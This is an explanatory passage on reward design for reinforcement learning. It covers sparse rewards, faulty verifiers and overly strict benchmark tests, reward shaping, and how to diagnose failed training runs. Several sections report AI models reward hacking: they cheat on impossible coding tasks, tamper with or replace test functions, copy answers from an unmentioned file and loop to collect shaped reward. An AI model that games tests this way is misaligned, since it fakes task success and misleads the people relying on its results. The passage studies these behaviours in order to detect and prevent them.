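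The most common causes were differences in wording, formatting and notation. For example, an answer might give an interval where the reference had an inequality. The 38.5 percent is a share of the rejected answers, not of all correct answers.

Xu and colleagues also checked the verifier while training two models with GRPO on 5,000 hard problems. About 20 percent of all answers were correct but rejected. Early in training of Qwen2.5-7B, the verifier rejected all eight attempts on 50 percent of problems, while the language models judged all eight wrong on only 35 percent. So on about 15 percent of problems, every attempt appeared to fail when at least one was correct. This share may be unusually high because the researchers chose problems with low measured success rates, and the verifier tends to check more of those problems badly.

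Rejecting correct answers can also train the model to avoid them. If four of eight answers are correct but the verifier accepts only one, GRPO gives the accepted answer an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven −0.38, so training makes the three rejected correct answers less likely. To reduce such errors, Xu and colleagues trained a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based verifier rejects. Using this model in training raised success rates by up to 10 percent on their tests and made learning faster.

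Reading a few rejected answers is often enough to find a problem this common. If 38.5 percent of the rejected answers are correct, a random sample of ten will include at least one correct one more than 99 percent of the time.

### Tests that only one solution can pass

Software tests can be faulty even if they accept a known solution. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects, checks a model's repair with tests that mostly came from the same code change as the human repair. The human repair therefore passes, but a different correct repair may fail. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* identified overly specific tests as a problem in the original benchmark. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems and selected 500 better ones.

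That review missed a lot. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one and found serious faults in 59.4 percent:

| Fault | Share of audited problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details of one particular implementation | 35.5% |
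| Tests check for features the description never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. The 59.4 percent rate applies only to the audited problems, which were ones that models struggled with. The 82 or so faulty problems are about 16 percent of the benchmark's 500, but they are concentrated among the problems that models keep failing, where a designer is likely to blame a sparse reward.

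Passing a test does not prove that the test is fair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning included details of a later version of the software that it had probably seen in training. One of these details was the name of a parameter that the tests required but the description did not.

OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review judged 27.4 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, while engineers judged 34.1 percent to be. The faults included tests that were too weak and tests that were too strict, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The best models already passed 80.3 percent of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones.

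These are benchmarks, but a designer who trains a model to repair software may use the same kind of test as the reward. The original solution will pass almost by definition, so the useful check is to score a second correct solution, written by someone who has not seen the tests.

### Tasks with no honest solution

A designer can also test for exploits by giving the agent a task that it can't legitimately complete. In DoorKey, for example, we could remove the key. Under the original reward, every policy would then earn 0. With the bonus of 0.02 per step forward, the circling agent would still earn 6.40, so none of its reward depends on doing the task.

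*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) builds such tasks for coding models by changing tests so that they contradict the written task description. The "one-off" version changes the expected result of one test, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The model is instructed to follow the description rather than the tests, so any pass counts as cheating.

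A language model made the changes, and the researchers checked them on SWE-bench by testing the original human repair and one that changed nothing, both of which should fail. They removed 8.8 percent of the one-off changes and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones because at least one repair passed. They couldn't do this check on LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, because it lacks standard solutions.

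GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, it cheated 92 percent of the time with loose instructions and 1 percent with strict ones. Letting it stop and ask for human help reduced its cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54 to 9 percent. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but models then did worse on the original tasks.

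Later models vary too. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5 percent of a set of impossible coding problems, or 20 percent when told not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45 percent, or 37.5 percent when told not to. In November 2026, Ghosh tested newer models on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7 percent, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8 percent and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7 percent. The three studies used different tasks and instructions, so their rates are not directly comparable.

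All these rates describe finished models. To diagnose a training run, a designer would give the current policy impossible tasks and score its attempts with the training reward. If it earns any reward, either the policy can earn reward without doing the task or the test is faulty. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) gives examples of undeserved passes on ordinary tasks where the verifier was too weak and there was no good evidence of an exploit. The reward needs fixing whether the cause is an exploit or a weak verifier, but only an exploit is evidence about what the agent has learned to do.

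If the policy earns no reward on 100 impossible tasks, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that it would exploit the reward on at most about 3 percent of similar tasks.

### An order for the tests

The cheapest tests come first, and none of the first four requires further training.

1. **Judge some attempts without using the reward.** Read or watch a few dozen, including some with zero reward, and check that they finish within the length limit. If all of them really failed, the verifier is probably not rejecting correct work on a large scale. Why they failed is still undecided.
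2. **Score known solutions.** Compare at least two different correct solutions with the agent's average attempt and its highest-scoring failures. If a failure earns as much as a correct solution or more, the reward needs repair before any more training. If every correct solution earns more, we can rule out that these failures pay better than success, but not that the reward has an undiscovered loophole.
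3. **Try an impossible version of the task.** Any reward for completing it rules out the idea that only real success pays, provided the task is truly impossible. No reward in $n$ attempts makes an exploit more common than about $3/n$ unlikely, but only for this policy on this kind of task.
4. **Count how often the reward varies.** If most groups of attempts contain different rewards, all-zero groups can't explain the failure, although the differences may be noise or have nothing to do with success. If every attempt gets zero, the number of attempts limits how common rewarded behaviour can be. It doesn't show whether the reward is correct.
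5. **Train on easier instances or later starts, with the same reward rule.** If the agent then succeeds at the full task, the reward was good enough to learn from, and the original run lacked signal or practice. If it still fails, the cause could be the choice of easier tasks, the algorithm, a bug, the agent's capacity, or a flaw in the reward that the earlier tests missed.

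## Can a sparse reward lead to reward hacking?

A run that is failing because its reward is too rare can later fail because of reward hacking. The designer may add rewards for intermediate steps, which the agent then collects instead of finishing the task. The agent may also exploit a loophole in the original reward if the loophole is easier to find than an honest solution.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

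In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent had to learn both to balance and to steer, so it was unlikely to reach the goal by chance. To guide it, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal, but in their first experiments they did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their explanation that this behaviour was "actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". On each lap, the agent earned reward while riding towards the goal and lost nothing while riding away.

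Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, followed by a goal. The agent can move forward or back. Each move between positions costs 1, and the final move into the goal earns 100, so going straight there from the first position is worth 97. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every forward move between positions. The direct route is now worth 106, but moving forward and then back earns $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$, and the agent can repeat this any number of times. After 107 round trips, it has earned more than the direct route would give.

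The DoorKey reward of 0.02 per forward step had the same flaw. Both bonuses reward movement that the agent can undo and repeat, so it can keep collecting reward without making progress.

### What 30 experts did with a reward that worked

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found that people trained in reinforcement learning often make this kind of mistake. In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92 percent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers then gave 30 people, mostly PhD students, an hour to train the best agent they could in Hungry-Thirsty, the grid world where an agent can't eat while it is thirsty. Participants chose the algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

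The true objective was for the agent to be fed for as many steps as possible. A reward of 1 for each fed step and 0 otherwise measures this exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 97 percent of participants added some form of reward shaping.

To find out which behaviour would maximise these rewards, Booth and colleagues used value iteration to calculate the best policy for each one, so poor training could not explain any failures. They then compared its performance with that of the best policy for the simple reward. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 percent of the submitted rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 47 percent did when they were in opposite corners. So 53 percent of participants had written a reward that failed to describe the task in at least some layouts.

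One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for neither. Each number looks reasonable by itself, but the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. The agent then gets 0.3 on most steps. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in this participant's grid, and the agent manages to eat ten times before it gets thirsty and has to walk back. The whole trip earns roughly

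$$9 \times 0.3 + 10 \times 1 - 9 \times 1 = 3.7$$

over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Many trips would go worse, because the agent would get thirsty before it reached the food.

Most participants (83 percent) chose rewards by asking how good each state was. Only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time, so a small reward the agent can collect on every step may be worth more than a large one that is harder to get. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the faulty rewards, and it also explains the bicycle example.

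Trial and error also tended to fit the reward to a particular training setup. Of 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68 percent) had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of these algorithms, one participant's discarded reward scored 138,092 over training, compared with 1,031 for the reward they submitted. This test is somewhat harsh because it ignores the algorithm and settings that the participant had chosen for their reward.

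A larger experiment without participants supports the finding. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost uncorrelated with the old one (Kendall's tau-b of 0.07). A designer who picks the best of several shaped rewards may therefore have found one that suits only the current settings, and may have to start again when those change. In a smaller test with 107 rewards, the simple reward for being fed was the best for two of the four algorithms.

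### Shaping that keeps the ranking

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known shaping bugs to the form of the added reward and proposed one that avoids them. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it gets the usual reward plus

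$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent gains reward by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses it again by moving back.

To see why this doesn't change the best policy, add up the discounted extra rewards over an episode of $n$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on the starting state, so the returns of all policies shift by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

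In Klassen's example, the four positions could have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Shaping still adds 3 to the reward for a forward move, but it now subtracts 3 for a backward move, so a round trip is worth −2, as it was before shaping.

The condition on the end of the episode is easy to get wrong. Suppose a designer shapes the original DoorKey reward with a potential of 0 at the start, 0.2 once the agent has the key and 0.6 once the door is open, without discounting. An agent that opens the door and then sits in a corner gains 0.6. When time runs out, the potential should drop to zero, cancelling the 0.6. If the program subtracts the 0.6 only when the agent reaches the goal, the agent in the corner keeps it, while a successful agent gets only the original reward. That reward falls below 0.6 after about 44 percent of the permitted steps, so from then on the agent would do better to wait outside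 the goal.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form can change the best policy in some environment, though not necessarily in a given one.

### What potential-based shaping leaves unsolved

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, but that doesn't help an agent find it quickly. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that a Q-learning agent makes the same updates whether it receives the shaping reward or instead starts with the potentials as its value estimates. Shaping is therefore a first guess at how good each state is, and a bad guess can slow the agent down. For example, a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal discourages an agent from walking around a wall.

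The ideal potential for each state is the discounted reward that the best policy would collect from there. Klassen notes that this potential makes learning easy. But a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task, so in practice the designer has to estimate them. For a grid where each step gives a reward of -1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80 percent of the time, Klassen describes using the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

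The cancellation that makes potential-based shaping safe can also make it useless for language models. GRPO usually gives each answer a single total reward. All the answers in a group start from the same problem, so without discounting, shaping adds the same number to each total. Subtracting the group's mean removes that number, and a group of wrong answers still gives no signal. This kind of shaping can help only if the algorithm uses rewards from individual steps.

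Potential-based shaping also can't fix a wrong reward. If the best policy under the CoastRunners score is to circle the lagoon, that will still be the best policy after shaping, and a good potential may help the agent find it sooner.

### When the exploit is easier to find

An agent can also move from too little signal to reward hacking while the reward stays the same. Suppose a language model gets 1 for passing a test, and it can pass either by solving the problem or by tampering with the test. At first, it tampers successfully once in 1,000 attempts. How often it solves the problem depends on the difficulty:

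| Honest success rate | Groups of 16 with an honest success | Share of rewarded answers that are exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 9% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 50% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 99.9% |

The loophole is the same in every row. On the easiest problem, honest solutions earn nearly all the reward, so training mostly teaches the model to solve problems. On the hardest problem, the model would find its first exploit after about 63 groups on average, and its first honest solution after about 62,500. Because training can reinforce only what the model has tried, it will reinforce tampering.

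GRPO adds to this effect, because a rewarded answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group earn the reward. GRPO therefore reinforces a successful exploit more strongly on a problem the model can't solve.

As the exploit becomes more common, other answers become rarer. If the exploit makes up 99 percent of answers and the others all become rarer by the same factor, the honest success rate on the hardest problem drops from one in a million to one in 100 million.

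### Boats that never complete a lap

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) observed language models settling on an exploit without ever trying the intended solution. They converted small grid worlds for studying AI safety into text, then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of these worlds. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track but is rewarded for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The models learned to step onto one arrow tile, step back and repeat.

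For the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, the reward rose to about 22, while the score for the true objective, which training did not use, ended near 0. Completing laps would have scored about 50. Before training, all the models had scored near the bottom on both measures, so the gap came from training. According to Çağatan and Zhao, the models never sampled the lap-completing policy, so GRPO could not compare it with the exploit.

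A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the task. It averaged 24 for reward and 48 for the true objective. In Ng's comparison of a known solution with the agent's behaviour, the honest policy would therefore earn about two points more, which would suggest that the search is at fault. That diagnosis would be partly right, as it was for the 5-point pit. But such a small difference in reward gives a model little reason to switch, even if it does try a lap.

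Ordinary exploration aids did not help much. In a task that penalizes a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, a prompt encouraging exploration delayed the exploit but did not prevent it, and giving credit to individual steps made no difference. Çağatan and Zhao also tried a bonus for more varied word choices. A small bonus did not stop the exploits, and one ten times larger made the models incoherent. Varying individual words is probably a poor way to discover a plan that takes many consistent steps.

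Another of their tasks, Island Navigation, produced behaviour that looks like reward hacking but isn't, because the reward is identical to the measure of true performance. The agent has to reach a goal without walking into water, and it loses 1 point for each step. Most of the models learned to head for the water. They seem to have mistaken it for the goal, and GRPO reinforced this because drowning early took fewer steps than wandering around. The models had not found the goal often enough to learn that it was better. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model did learn to reach the goal and got close to the maximum reward, which shows that the reward could train a successful agent.

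### Do harder tasks produce more exploits?

If models use exploits because they can't complete a task honestly, making the task harder should increase cheating even if the loopholes stay the same. Thaman (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* with 13 models that could run commands and edit files, on tasks that included cleaning data and searching logs. In one attempt, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands to do properly. Instead, it found an answer file that the task description had not mentioned and copied the answers in two commands.

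Each task had a standard and a hard version. The hard versions had more data, tighter time and memory limits, and extra hidden checks, but were meant to have the same exploits. Successful honest attempts took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
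| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| Average of all 13 models | 4.6% | 9.2% |

The rate rose for all 13 models, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the individual increases were not significant for models that started near zero. Thaman concludes that models are more likely to cheat when the honest solution is complicated compared with the shortcut.

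Part of the increase may simply be due to the hard tasks being longer. They took about twice as many tool calls, and the average exploit rate also doubled. A model with the same small chance of cheating at every step would cheat more often on longer tasks, whether or not it found the honest solution difficult. The hard versions also contained more decoy files, which may have raised the exploit rate too.

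These were finished models that had not been trained on the tasks, so the results show how often they tried exploits but not how further training would have changed their behaviour. However, training can reinforce the behaviour that a model tries. If harder tasks make exploits more common and honest successes rarer, both changes increase the share of reward that goes to exploits.

### Do denser rewards reduce hacking?

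Many people believe that rewarding partial progress leaves less room for hacking. The probability example partly supports this, because partial credit could lead a model to the honest solution before it finds the exploit. The bicycle example is a reason for doubt, because each added reward also gives the model something new to exploit.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared sparse and dense rewards directly. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function that tested its code. Under the sparse reward, a program earned 3 points for correctness if it passed every test and none otherwise. Under the dense reward, it earned 3 points multiplied by the fraction of tests it passed.

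Hacking became widespread slightly later under the dense reward, but the difference was not statistically significant. The models discovered the exploit at about the same time under both rewards, so any delay came after the first hack. By the end of training, the models hacked almost the same amount under both rewards and performed only slightly better under the dense one.

Wong and colleagues found that the first 50 hacks received a smaller advantage under the dense reward, probably because the other answers were earning partial credit. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 hacks the test and the other 15 fail honestly. The hack has an advantage of 3.87 under the sparse reward. If seven of the honest failures pass 60 percent of the tests and the other eight pass none, the dense reward reduces this to about 2.0. But the hack still has the highest reward in the group, so training reinforces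 it.

The result suggests that making a reward denser is a poor substitute for closing a known loophole. But it comes from one small model and one loophole, so it doesn't show that dense rewards never help. They could help more if partial credit led the model to full solutions before it found an exploit.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

A designer who mistakes a sparse reward for a wrong one will probably rewrite it, and the rewrite may introduce a real flaw. Participants in Booth and colleagues' study could have used a reward that was both correct and learnable, but more than half of them submitted one that failed in some layouts. Such a flaw may be hard to notice, because shaped rewards are often easy to earn and the return climbs soon after the change. The agent appears to be learning the task, but it may only be learning to collect the shaped reward, for example by riding in circles.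 The designer can detect this by counting successes by the original rule, and can easily go back if the original reward was kept.

The opposite mistake is to treat an exploited flaw in the reward as a lack of signal and respond with more training, more exploration or a larger model. On the hardest problem in the probability example, sampling ten times as many answers would produce ten times as many honest solutions and exploits, so 99.9 percent of the rewarded answers would still be exploits. A larger model may also be better at exploiting the flaw, as Pan and colleagues found with the car that blocked the ramp.

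Training on a flawed reward also makes the repair harder. Suppose the designer notices the tampering only when it makes up 99 percent of the model's answers, and then fixes the test. Tampering now earns nothing, and honest solutions have become 100 times rarer, so in nearly every group, all the answers receive zero reward. The reward is now correct but too sparse for this model to learn from. Going back to a checkpoint from before the exploit spread would restore the original success rate of one in a million, which is still too low without easier problems or some other help.

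It is therefore better to close loopholes before making tasks harder or training for longer, and this need not lower task completion much. Thaman removed files that gave away answers, protected the grading code and added checks on intermediate steps, among other changes. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the task completion rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent.
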